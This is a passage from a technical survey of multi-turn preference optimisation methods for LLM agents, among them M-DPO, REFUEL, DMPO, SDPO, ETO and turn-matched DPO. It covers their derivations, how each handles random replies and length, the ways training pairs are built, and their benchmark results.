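M-DPO leaves out the residual, so it trains the model to make the third column equal the utility. After a useful reply, the column is 0.285 too low, and training raises the probability of the whole attempt, including program A. After a useless reply, training wrongly lowers that probability. These changes to A's probability partly cancel over many attempts because the effect of luck averages to zero. They don't cancel exactly, because the loss is not linear in the margin, and some of the correction falls on the second turn, where the optimal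 policy needed none.

No policy can make the third column match the utility in every row, because the useful reply would have to follow program A 64% of the time and the agent cannot influence the service. Theoretical work often avoids this problem through its assumptions. For example, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) assumes deterministic transitions in its analysis of DPO.

The residual matters less when the agent can recover from a bad reply. With $\beta = 0.1$, it shrinks to about ±0.07 in this example because the optimal policy then almost always finds the right answer from either state. If the useless reply were a time-out that made success impossible, the residual at the same $\beta$ would be about ±0.49.

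Xiong and colleagues bound the residual, which they call $C$. With probability at least 0.9,

$$|C| \le 4\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\sigma_h^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $\sigma_h^2$ is the variance of the next state's value, given the history and the turn just written. In the example $\sigma_1 = 0.285$, so the bound is 1.14, which is more than the whole difference in utility between success and failure. The bound is useful mainly for showing that the error disappears as the replies become predictable.

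### A learned value as a margin

For random replies, Xiong and colleagues propose training a second network to estimate the value of each state, using it to estimate $C$ by sampling, and adding the estimate to the preference loss as a margin. Written out, with $\hat C$ for the estimate, the loss would be

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{h} \Delta_\theta(a^w_h) + \hat C(\tau^w) - \beta \sum_{h} \Delta_\theta(a^l_h) - \hat C(\tau^l)\Big)\Big].$$

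Suppose the preferred attempt used A, received the useful reply and succeeded, while the rejected attempt used B and failed. The optimal policy's log-ratios give a margin of 0.267 + 0.448 = 0.715. Adding the residual of 0.285 gives 1, the true difference in utility.

The remedy loses much of DPO's simplicity because it needs a value network, as well as several replies to the same turn to estimate the average reply. A simulated customer can supply those replies, but a real one can't. Xiong and colleagues remark that the boundary between direct preference learning and ordinary reinforcement learning blurs at this point, and leave the method to future work. Nobody seems to have published exactly this loss since, though several methods contain parts of it.

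*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) had addressed random replies a few months earlier. Its method, MTPO, compares two complete conversations and trains a value network that scores the state at each turn. The value is an average over possible replies, so an action gets no credit for a lucky reply. However, MTPO uses the value in a policy-gradient update and has no DPO-style margin.

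Shani and colleagues tested MTPO on simulated lessons in which a teacher model adapts to a student model, with Google's Gemini Ultra as the judge. For teachers with 3 billion parameters, the judge preferred lessons from a variant of MTPO to those from a single-turn method in 95% of comparisons, and to those from a multi-turn method that first learned a reward model in 86%. For teachers with 770 million parameters, the figures were 72% and 71%. The researchers label whole conversations because a rater who hasn't seen what the user says next can't easily tell whether asking for more details was better than answering at once.

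*Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) introduced OREO, which trains a value network and the policy together and improved on DPO on GSM8K, MATH and the household tasks of ALFWorld. As the survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) writes it, OREO tries to satisfy

$$V(s_h) - V(s_{h+1}) = r(s_h, a_h) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)}$$

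at every turn, with the next state a fixed function of the present state and action. This is the same relation as in the M-DPO derivation, and with random replies it fails by that turn's share of the residual. So OREO has the value network that Xiong and colleagues called for but doesn't use it to remove luck. *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) also trains a value network beside DPO and even uses a margin, but the margin serves to rank steps in written solutions, where there are no outside replies.

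*SWEET-RL* (2025) learns the *advantage* of each turn, $Q_h - V_h$, from preferences between whole trajectories. Its critic, the network that scores each turn, takes as input some information available only during training. The advantages in a trajectory sum to its utility minus both the first state's value and the residual, so comparing these sums leaves out luck, as M-DPO does.

### Two continuations of one history

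Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, found a way to average out luck without a value network. Their method, REFUEL, has the current model start a conversation, stops at a random turn $h$, and samples two alternative turns, $a_h$ and $a'_h$, from the same history. The model then continues both conversations to the end, and a reward model scores them $u$ and $u'$. Training minimises

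$$\Big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta(a_h) - \beta\,\Delta_\theta(a'_h) - (u - u')\Big)^2,$$

where the reference model is the policy from the previous round. (Gao and colleagues write $1/\eta$ for $\beta$.)

A single difference $u - u'$ depends partly on luck, but the prediction that minimises the squared error is the average difference, which equals the difference between the two turns' $Q$ values. In the changed example, program A succeeds half the time and B a fifth of the time. The difference in utility is 1 in 40% of comparisons, −1 in 10% and 0 in the rest, so the regression predicts 0.3, the true difference in success rates. DPO would discard the ties. A beats B in four-fifths of the remaining pairs, which corresponds to a reward gap of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ under the Bradley-Terry model, although the utilities can never differ by more than 1.

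Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to talk for up to five turns with a user simulated by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. GPT-4 compared the trained models' outputs with the original model's on 500 test prompts. Averaged over the five turns, REFUEL won 56.6% of comparisons after two rounds of training, against 53.7% for the best of four DPO versions. REFUEL was slightly behind three of the DPO versions at the first turn, but led the best of them by about six points at the fifth, 58.6% to 52.4%. With 500 prompts, each turn's figure has a standard error of about two points.

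The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how each method treats random replies. REFUEL trained at every turn and used conversations begun by the current model, while no DPO version did both. A version of the regression that trained at every turn but used recorded histories had a win rate of 54.2%, so the source of the histories accounts for some of the gain.

REFUEL also has to return to an earlier point and continue from there twice. In a conversation with a simulated user, this only requires giving the model the same text again. If the agent has placed an order or deleted a file, someone also has to restore the environment.

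Giving both attempts the same chance events, for example by making a simulated service fail for both or for neither, can make training updates more variable in online reinforcement learning that scores each attempt against a group of others. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) shows this in a one-choice task where chance turned 10% of successes into failures. Sharing the chance event across a group of eight attempts cut the variance of the difference between two rewards from 0.495 to 0.450. But it more than doubled the variance of the training update, from 0.0026 to 0.0058, because one unlucky event could erase the signal from the whole group.

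### DMPO and the visits constraint

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that the normalising constant $Z$, which cancels in single-response DPO, cannot cancel in a multi-turn task. The two attempts being compared soon reach different states, each with its own $Z(s)$. Their loss, DMPO, therefore applies the penalty to differences in how often the model and the reference model visit each pair of state and action, rather than to differences in their choices at each state.

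Shi and colleagues number the turns from 0 to $T-1$ and discount later turns by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The discounted frequency of visits, or *occupancy measure*, is

$$d^\pi(s,a) = \frac{p_0 + \gamma\, p_1 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} p_{T-1}}{1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at turn $t$.

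The policy then maximises the expected reward under $d^\pi$, minus $\beta$ times the divergence of $d^\pi$ from $d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$. The solution has the same form as in DPO,

$$d^{\pi^*}(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta},$$

except that a single $Z$ now covers all states and actions. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log Z$ at every turn. Over a trajectory these terms add up to $\beta \log Z$ times $1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}$, which depends on the length. Shi and colleagues divide each trajectory's total reward by that sum, so that $Z$ cancels even between attempts of different lengths.

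What remains is to express $d$ through the model's own probabilities. The chance of reaching a state and acting there is a product of all the turns and replies up to that point. In the ratio of the new policy to the reference, the replies' probabilities cancel. The first turn's log-ratio then appears in the terms for every turn of the attempt, the second turn's in all but one, and the last turn's only in its own. Collecting them gives

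$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1} \phi(t,T_w)\,\Delta_\theta(a^w_t) - \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1} \phi(t,T_l)\,\Delta_\theta(a^l_t)\Big)\Big], \qquad \phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

(The paper's printed product for $d$ leaves out the probability of the current action, but the formula for $\phi$ includes it.) For an attempt of five turns with $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights are:

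| Turn, counted from 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $\phi(t,5)$ | 1 | 0.756 | 0.536 | 0.338 | 0.160 |

M-DPO gives every turn a weight of 1. DMPO's weights would fall from turn to turn even without discounting. In a five-turn attempt, they approach 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. They also depend on length in a way that reduces the greater total weight of longer attempts but doesn't eliminate it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights add up to 2.79 for five turns and 7.23 for twenty, so the longer attempt has 2.6 times the total weight, compared with four times when every turn has a weight of 1.

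### Does the normalising constant really fail to cancel?

The problem that DMPO is meant to solve does not arise when replies are fixed. Shi and colleagues apply the single-response formula at each state with that turn's immediate reward, but the optimal policy for a multi-turn task depends on $Q$, which also includes future value. With fixed replies, $\beta$ times the log-ratio of turn $h$ equals $V_{h+1} - V_h$, so the intermediate values cancel in the sum over the attempt, as in the M-DPO derivation. This leaves only the utility and the first state's value, which is the same for both attempts whatever their lengths.

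In DMPO, as in M-DPO, the probabilities of random replies cancel in the ratio, but the preference label still reflects which replies the agent happened to get.

Shi and colleagues concede that no policy may be able to reach the optimum in their formula, because each new state has to contain the previous state and action. They describe DMPO as a good approximation that is exact in many cases. It is not exact in the original two-program example, where replies are fixed and only the final answer earns a reward. The first turn earns nothing, so the formula leaves programs A and B equally frequent. But it also has the agent visit the state after A 1.77 times as often as the state after B. These results contradict each other, because the agent reaches the state after A exactly when it has written A. Rewarding only the final answer is common in agent training, so this is a serious limitation of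 the theory. DMPO is better understood as a way of weighting turns, and experiments have to determine whether the weights help.

Shi and colleagues tested them on WebShop (a simulated shopping site), ScienceWorld (a text game of school science experiments) and ALFWorld. The preferred trajectories were recorded expert attempts, and the rejected ones were the fine-tuned model's own attempts. In the first setting, called "noisy", many of the rejected attempts contained repeated actions or meaningless text. The scores are average rewards between 0 and 1 over three training seeds, and "new" marks types of tasks that were absent from training.

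| Model and loss | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.474 | 0.540 |
| Llama-2-7B, DMPO | 0.666 | 0.619 | 0.584 | 0.433 | 0.550 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 0.637 | 0.700 | 0.629 | 0.745 | 0.883 |
| Mistral-7B, DMPO | 0.643 | 0.708 | 0.651 | 0.742 | 0.888 |

DMPO scores higher in eight of the ten comparisons, by 0.005 to 0.025. The largest difference in the table is a loss of 0.041 for Llama-2 on ALFWorld. Several of the gains, such as Mistral's on WebShop, are no larger than the variation between seeds.

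After removing the noisy attempts, Shi and colleagues compared DMPO with ETO, a method that applies the plain summed loss to whole trajectories. With Llama-2, DMPO scored 0.701 on WebShop against 0.698 for ETO, 0.724 against 0.685 on ScienceWorld, and 0.617 against 0.611 on ScienceWorld's new tasks. Only the gain from 0.685 to 0.724 clearly exceeds the variation between seeds.

The best evidence for the weights is a test in which Shi and colleagues sorted the noisy rejected attempts on ScienceWorld by length into three groups with equal numbers of pairs. DPO's score fell quickly as the rejected attempts became longer, while DMPO's held steady. They attribute this to the length normalisation, but the discount may explain it just as well, since a long, repetitive attempt has most of its useless actions near the end, where the discount gives them little weight. On WebShop, a small $\gamma$ worked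 better with noisy data and a large one with clean data. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the second turn has a weight of about 0.1 and the third about 0.01, so the model learns little from any turn but the first.

### Segments of equal length

Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) raise two objections to DMPO in *SDPO*. The first is that DMPO counts the discount twice, since $\gamma^t$ appears both in the occupancy measure and in the trajectory's total reward. This doesn't affect the loss, because the factor in the occupancy measure is the same for the new policy and the reference. It cancels in their ratio, leaving only the discount on the reward.

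Their second objection, that DMPO divides by length without a proof, is stronger. The division changes what counts as a good attempt. If a correct final answer earns 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, a five-turn success has a normalised score of 0.16 and a twenty-turn success has one of 0.015. Under the preference model, a judge would then barely prefer the long success to a failure.

SDPO (segment-level DPO) avoids the division by comparing parts of conversations with the same number of turns. Ma and colleagues developed it on SOTOPIA, a benchmark of role-played social situations, such as negotiations, in which each speaker has a private goal. They took conversations in which their agent scored below 7 out of 10 on its goal and asked GPT-4o to find the turn that went wrong. The agent then replayed the conversation five times from just before that turn. If the best replay improved on the original, GPT-4o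 selected the segment responsible for the improvement, and the researchers paired it with a rejected segment of equal length from the original. This produced 1,019 pairs, 89% of them with three-turn segments. Three of the researchers checked 40 pairs and judged GPT-4o's choice of the faulty turn clearly wrong in two on average and ambiguous in about eleven.

Starting from the faulty turn also reduces the effect of luck. Ma and colleagues point out that if the agent replays a whole conversation, its score may improve only because the other speaker behaved differently. A short segment gives the other speaker less opportunity to change the result, but luck can still affect the score within the segment or after it.

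The SDPO loss adds up the log-ratios over the segments, from the faulty turn $e$ onwards, with equal weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{t \ge e} \big(\Delta_\theta(a^w_t) - \Delta_\theta(a^l_t)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

The last step of this derivation doesn't follow, although Ma and colleagues present the result as a rigorous consequence of the occupancy measure. The reward at each turn contains the log-ratios of all earlier turns, which is why DMPO's weights fall with each turn. Adding the rewards over a three-turn segment should therefore give the turns weights of 3, 2 and 1. The published loss gives each a weight of 1, and Ma and colleagues don't explain the change.

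The M-DPO derivation justifies the equal weights better. With fixed replies, the log-ratios summed over a segment equal the value of its end state minus the value of its start state, all divided by $\beta$. Both segments start from the same history, so the loss compares the two end states. This argument requires the label to reflect how promising those end states are, but it doesn't require the segments to have equal lengths.

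The main results use a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. The figures average the scores for goals (0 to 10) and relationships (−5 to 5) over three conversation partners: the model itself, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.16 |
| DPO on single turns | 5.34 |
| DMPO | 5.43 |
| ETO | 5.45 |
| SDPO | 5.63 |

SDPO also scores highest for each partner on both measures, although each figure comes from a single test run. DMPO and ETO trained on the same pairs, and the 0.02 difference between their scores is not evidence that DMPO's weights help. SDPO used different pairs as well as a different loss, so the table alone doesn't show which change improved its scores.

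Another experiment kept SDPO's pairs but varied the segment lengths. When the agent talked to itself, the goal score was 7.95 with one turn on each side of the pair, 8.40 with three, 8.34 with five and 8.56 with the lengths GPT-4o chose. Using everything after the faulty turn, with unequal lengths, gave 8.19. These results support the choice of segment more directly than the main table does.

Training collapsed when the rejected segment was longer than the preferred one, with three rejected turns against one preferred turn or five against three. When these lengths were reversed, the agent still worked but scored lower, at 7.77 and 8.07. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the normalising constant, which no longer cancels, but that doesn't explain why training collapsed in only one direction. A simpler explanation is that when the rejected segment is longer, the model can lower the loss by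 making every turn less probable. If every turn loses 1 in log-probability, the margin rises by $2\beta$ with three rejected turns and one preferred turn, but falls when the lengths are reversed.

### Averages over tokens and turns

Much recent work handles length more simply, by averaging over tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, divides each response's summed log-ratio by its number of tokens and sets $\beta$ to 5. An average log-ratio of 0.01 per token then gives a 200-token response and a 1,000-token response the same implicit reward, 0.05. Values of $\beta$ are not comparable between averaged and summed losses. For a 50-token response, a $\beta$ of 5 with an average has the same effect per token as 0.1 with a sum, and for longer responses its effect per token is weaker.

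*When and What to Teach* (2026), a paper on web agents, averages over turns instead. It does this in both DPO and SimPO, a related loss that has no reference model and includes a fixed target margin between the two scores. Averaging over turns prevents an attempt with many turns from dominating, but a long turn still counts for more than a short one.

With these averages, log-ratios no longer correspond exactly to utility. When replies are fixed, two successful attempts at the same problem should have the same summed log-ratio under the optimal policy. If the loss equalises the averages instead, an attempt five times as long must have a summed log-ratio five times as large.

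Padding the shorter attempt does not solve the problem either. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026) trains phone-operating agents to follow users' privacy preferences. Following these preferences can add or remove whole steps, so aligning two attempts requires "no action" placeholders, which enter the loss although they contain no information about what the user prefers. The method therefore suppresses the placeholders and gives more weight to privacy-related steps.

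### DMPO on terminal tasks

DMPO was still in use in 2026, when Peng, Zhang and colleagues applied it in *LiteCoder-Terminal* to an agent that works through a computer's command line. They automatically generated 602 practice environments, each with its own tests, and started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already fine-tuned on expert attempts. The model made two attempts in each environment. If one attempt passed a larger share of the tests, it became the preferred trajectory.

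| Percentage of tasks solved in one attempt | Terminal Bench 1.0 | Terminal Bench 2.0 | Terminal Bench Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.69 | 4.78 | 21.50 | 13.66 |
| SFT, then DMPO | 14.38 | 6.10 | 23.00 | 14.49 |

The gain on Terminal Bench 2.0 is smaller than the 1.83-point variation that Peng and colleagues report for the SFT model over four runs. They chose DMPO because, they argue, ordinary DPO treats the whole attempt as a single decision. That objection does not apply to the summed loss with masked replies.

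Attempts in this setting are long, and the expert ones average 27 turns. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the last turn of a 27-turn attempt would have a weight of 0.007, which could matter in tasks where the agent's final check decides whether the tests pass. Peng and colleagues did not train a version with equal weights, so their results don't establish whether the weighting helped or hurt.

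## Building pairs from whole trajectories

Pairs are easiest to collect from the agent's own attempts. The agent tries each task several times, a program labels each attempt by its final result, and a filter removes attempts whose label looks wrong. A success and a failure at the same task then form a trajectory-level pair. Tasks with only successes or only failures give no pair, and most recipes discard them.

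How many tasks this wastes depends on their difficulty. If the agent solves a task with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent attempts include both a success and a failure is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n .$$

If the agent solves a task half the time, six attempts have a 97% chance of producing a pair. If it solves the task only 5% of the time, the chance is 26% with six attempts and 79% with thirty. The chances are the same for a task it solves 95% of the time, so as the agent improves, it gets fewer pairs from easy tasks.

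### Random pairs from checked answers

Xiong and colleagues took their prompts from two existing collections that expanded the roughly 15,000 training problems of GSM8K and MATH, for instance by rewording a problem or by giving its answer and asking for one of the original numbers. They removed duplicates, checked for test problems, and randomly split the resulting 60,000 problems into three separate sets, one for each round of training.

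In each round, the current model makes 20 attempts at every problem and the previous round's model makes 10, which keeps the attempts varied. Each attempt is limited to six turns and 2,048 tokens. The sampling temperature is 1.0, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. A program compares each final answer with the known one and, after filtering, draws one success and one failure at random. In the first round, 30 attempts covered 92.5% of the problems, compared with 83% for 12 attempts and 60% for 6.

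A round typically yields 15,000 to 20,000 pairs. Each problem contributes at most one pair, so training uses no more than 40,000 of the roughly 600,000 attempts.

The filter is meant to remove memorised answers, which the model could have learned from its earlier training on solutions to the same GSM8K and MATH problems. If its program for the clips problem stops with an error and the model writes 72 anyway, training on this "success" would make it more likely to write the same broken program and to ignore errors. Xiong and colleagues therefore delete a success if the interpreter's last output before the answer is an error message. They keep an attempt in which the model fixes a misspelled variable, because the last output is then the correct result. They don't add the deleted attempts to the failures, although these would make good rejected examples. The filter also misses programs that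 run without errors but use faulty reasoning, and such false successes are one cause of over-optimisation.

With labels of only 1 and 0, the recipe can't compare two successes or two failures. A clean three-line solution gets the same label as a clumsy one that reaches the same answer.

### Expert successes against the agent's own failures

An agent that rarely succeeds may never produce the better half of a pair. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, took it from recorded expert attempts instead. Their method, exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), works as follows:

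1. Fine-tune the model on the expert attempts.
2. Freeze a copy of the current model as the reference model.
3. Let the model attempt every training task once, and record the environment's reward, between 0 and 1.
4. Compare this reward with the expert's reward for the same task. The attempt with the higher reward becomes the preferred one. If the rewards are equal, discard the pair.
5. Train on the pairs with the DPO loss, counting only the text the agent wrote.
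6. Go back to step 2 with the new model.

The agent's own attempt can be the preferred one in a pair. This matters on WebShop, where GPT-4 produced some of the expert attempts and Song and colleagues accepted any with a reward above 0.7, so the agent may score higher than the expert.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The scores below are average rewards multiplied by 100, and "new" again marks task types absent from training.

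| Benchmark | Training tasks | Turns per expert attempt | SFT | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 1,938 | 4.9 | 63.1 | 67.4 |
| ScienceWorld | 1,483 | 14.4 | 67.4 | 73.8 |
| ScienceWorld, new | | | 53.0 | 65.0 |
| ALFWorld | 3,321 | 10.1 | 60.0 | 68.6 |
| ALFWorld, new | | | 67.2 | 72.4 |

The ALFWorld gains are only 12 more tasks out of 140 and 7 more out of 134, so chance could explain much of them. The largest gain, on new ScienceWorld tasks, comes partly from partial credit. The average reward rose by 12 points, but the share of tasks the agent completed rose only from 73.5% to 78.2%.

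Scores on WebShop and ScienceWorld rose for two rounds and then declined. On ALFWorld only the first round helped, and after the second and third the agent did worse than after SFT alone. Song and colleagues attribute the declines to overfitting, since every round uses the same tasks and expert attempts, and add that ALFWorld's all-or-nothing reward makes the declines worse. Xiong and colleagues avoided overfitting to repeated tasks by using new problems in each round.

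ETO also needs a competent agent to start from. When Song and colleagues left out the expert attempts on WebShop and paired the untuned model's own attempts with each other, the model's score fell from 17.9 to 12.5. When they first trained the model to imitate its own best attempts, its score rose to 48.4, and ETO then added 2.8 points.

Another weakness of expert pairs is that the model can lower the loss by picking up the expert's phrasing, whether or not it learns to act better, because the expert wrote most of the preferred attempts and the agent wrote most of the rejected ones. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a more recent recipe of the same kind, trained agents to answer financial questions with a choice of 30 data tools per question. A model judge compared each of the fine-tuned agent's attempts with a reference attempt, and the researchers kept only the pairs that the reference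 won, so the agent wrote all of the rejected attempts and none of the preferred ones.

A separate model scored the correctness of the agents' final answers from 1 to 5. DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter agent's score from 2.05 to 2.96, mostly by reducing the share of attempts that ended without an answer from 43.9% to 5.8%. But the 8-billion-parameter agent's score fell from 2.75 to 2.46. Its tool calls rose from 5.8 to 7.0 per question, and Cao and colleagues found that it often filled its context with unhelpful data before reaching an answer.

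### Graded rewards and the choice of extremes

Many environments return a graded reward instead of only pass or fail. WebShop scores how well a purchase matches the request, and a programming task can count the tests that pass. Researchers can then rank attempts that a pass/fail checker would score the same. Roitman describes the common rule, which is to prefer the attempt with the highest reward on a task and reject the one with the lowest.

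Even a pass-or-fail result can become a graded score. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, make four attempts at each question and score each attempt by

$$S = R - 0.05\,\frac{U}{U_{\max}} - 0.05\,\frac{T}{T_{\max}},$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $U$ is the number of tool calls and $T$ the number of turns. The maxima are those of the four attempts. The two deductions add up to at most 0.1, so any correct attempt beats any wrong one, and among correct attempts the shortest wins.

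The formula works less well when all four attempts fail. If the longest attempt had three turns and three tool calls, it would score −0.1, while an attempt that gave up after one of each would score −0.033. Unless the program discards such groups, it would train the agent to give up early.

Pairing the best attempt with the worst can also work poorly when there are many attempts to choose from. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this on single chat responses scored by a reward model. As the number of samples per prompt rose from 5 to 200, these pairs brought no steady improvement, and results got worse with an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model of 8 billion parameters. Rejecting a response about two standard deviations below the mean reward worked better than rejecting the worst one. For this Llama model, it raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged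 by a model, by about 3 points to 48.2%. Pairs with rewards too close together also did badly. The win rate was 34.6% when the preferred response was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one was one standard deviation above.

The best-and-worst pairs had the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues read as a sign of overfitting. A more concrete explanation is that the worst of 200 responses is often bad in an obvious way that the model rarely repeats. They recommend pairing the best of all the samples with the worst of five random ones. This may not carry over to agents, whose rewards often have only a few possible values.

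### Preference trees

*Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) arranges attempts so that both members of each pair share the same history. The researchers used their dataset, UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, programming and logic, to train a family of models called Eurus.

The root of each tree is a problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models write solutions to it, each with reasoning and usually code, until the researchers have one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct one ends its branch. After the incorrect one, the model receives the interpreter's output, a notice that the answer is wrong and a comment from GPT-4, which has the reference answer. The model then tries again, and the researchers collect another pair of correct and incorrect solutions. Each tree has at most five turns.

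A tree three turns deep gives these pairs:

| Preferred path | Rejected path |
|---|---|
| right | wrong |
| wrong, right | wrong, wrong |
| wrong, wrong, right | wrong, wrong, wrong |

In each row, the two paths contain the same text up to the last turn, so the shared turns cancel out of the loss and only the last turn affects it. But a turn here is a whole solution, and the pair doesn't show where in the solution the mistake lies.

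Yuan and colleagues keep problems that the model always fails. If 20 samples contain no correct solution, they try progressively stronger models, up to GPT-4 Turbo, and as a last resort they give the model the reference solution to work from. They collected 86,000 problems and 220,000 pairs.

Training on these pairs, together with 340,000 pairs from general chat, had mixed results. DPO lowered the average score over a dozen benchmarks from 46.5 to 44.5 for a model based on Mistral-7B and from 46.6 to 42.4 for one based on Llama 3. KTO, on the same data, raised the averages to 48.8 and 49.4. Yuan and colleagues link the drop under DPO to a fall in the probability of the preferred solutions. Even with DPO, both models got better at solving mathematics problems over several turns with feedback. The Mistral model rose from 28.4% to 32.4% and the Llama model from 24.5% to 39.2%. The earlier fine-tuning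 had used only single-turn data, so this gain probably comes more from the trees than from the loss function.

### Blame for good turns

The main objection to trajectory-level pairs is that the label also covers turns that did not affect the result. Suppose an agent takes ten turns and fails because of one bad decision in the sixth. At the start of training, M-DPO pushes down the log-probability of every turn in the rejected attempt with the same weight, $\beta/2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that weight is 0.05 for the bad turn and for each of the nine good ones. *What Broke & Why* calls pairing whole runs a tempting shortcut, because most failed attempts look like this one.

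Luck makes the blame even less reliable. Suppose an agent uses two opening turns equally often and succeeds 50% of the time after one and 40% after the other. If we pair randomly drawn successes and failures and keep only the pairs whose openings differ, the success has the worse opening in 40% of them, and these pairs train the agent to prefer that opening. In the earlier two-program example, where the success rates were 80% and 20%, this happened in only one informative pair in 17.

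The damage is smaller than the number of turns suggests, because turns that both attempts share cancel out. Song and colleagues illustrate this with two attempts at a WebShop task in which the customer wants a hair growth treatment in the colour "3pc" for under \$40. Both agents search with the same words and open the same product. One buys it at once and gets a reward of 0.5. The other first clicks the "3pcs" option and gets 1.0.

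If these attempts formed a pair, the first turn would cancel exactly, since both agents wrote the same text in the same state. In the second turn, they click the same product but give different reasons. The loss includes the reasoning as well as the click, so this turn cancels only in part. The attempts first take different actions in the third turn, which is the divergence point. Here the loss correctly makes choosing the option more probable and buying immediately less probable.

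In the ten-turn case, pairing the failure with a success that has the same first five turns would penalise four good turns instead of nine. If the attempts differ from the first turn, little cancels. Even a useful tool call that appears later in both attempts follows a different history in each, so whether its two updates offset each other depends on how the model generalises.

A random pair contains only one successful trajectory, which may also lack a useful tool call that appears in the failed one. *TAPO* (2026) addresses the equivalent problem in online reinforcement learning, where it scores each attempt against a group of others. When a tool call in a failed attempt matches one in any successful attempt at the same question, TAPO treats the match as evidence that the call was useful and removes part of the penalty.

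Misplaced blame also averages out to some extent, because good turns appear more often in successes than in failures. The M-DPO derivation shows that the loss still has the right optimum when replies are fixed and labels follow the preference model. Misplaced blame is therefore mainly a source of noise, which more pairs can reduce.

Outcome labels take so little compute that it is often practical to build more pairs. Checking a final answer takes one comparison, whereas estimating the value of each of the first nine turns in a ten-turn attempt takes 90 more rollouts, at ten continuations per turn.

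Training on preferences between single turns can be worse than no preference training when each label comes from a single continuation. Song and colleagues tried a version of ETO that followed the expert up to some turn, let the agent continue from there once, and used the final reward to decide whether the expert's next turn or the agent's was better. On WebShop, the settings that scored 67.4 with pairs of whole attempts scored only 8.3 with these pairs. A lower learning rate and a larger $\beta$ raised the score to 62.8, still slightly below SFT, and a mixture of both kinds of pairs reached 64.3. Song and colleagues suspect that one continuation doesn't measure the quality of a turn accurately enough.

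With better labels, comparing individual actions can work better than pairing whole runs. *What Broke & Why* reports that pairing whole runs lowers the success rate by about 6.5%, citing *TGPO* (2025), which merges a web agent's attempts into a tree and compares the actions that branch from the same state.

### Aligning the turns of two attempts

Truong and colleagues raise the same objection for current agents, and their remedy needs no further rollouts. A program matches each turn of the preferred attempt with a similar turn of the rejected one, keeping the order of both. Two turns count as similar if they take the same action, use the same tool and have overlapping records of what the agent has found so far. Each matched pair of turns then gets a DPO term of its own:

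$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{(i,j)\in A} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta(a^w_i) - \beta\,\Delta_\theta(a^l_j)\big)\Big],$$

where $A$ is the set of matches. Truong and colleagues add this to the ordinary trajectory-level loss. In the full method they also multiply each term by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the value of $\sigma$ for that pair, so that pairs the model already ranks correctly count for less.

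A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained to plan searches, calculations and other tool calls. The scores are percentages of correct answers on Bamboogle and 2Wiki, two sets of questions that require several searches; GAIA, a test for general assistants; and the 2024 AIME mathematics competition.

| Training | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | GAIA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4 | 60.0 | 17.2 | 16.7 |
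| Trajectory-level DPO | 61.6 | 61.5 | 21.3 | 30.0 |
| With matched turns | 76.0 | 76.0 | 36.2 | 43.3 |
| With matched turns and weighting | 81.6 | 81.5 | 41.7 | 50.0 |

Matching turns adds 13 to 15 points on every test. The AIME has only 30 problems, so its gains amount to only a few more correct answers (from 9 to 13 and then 15), but the gains on the other tests are too large and consistent to dismiss.

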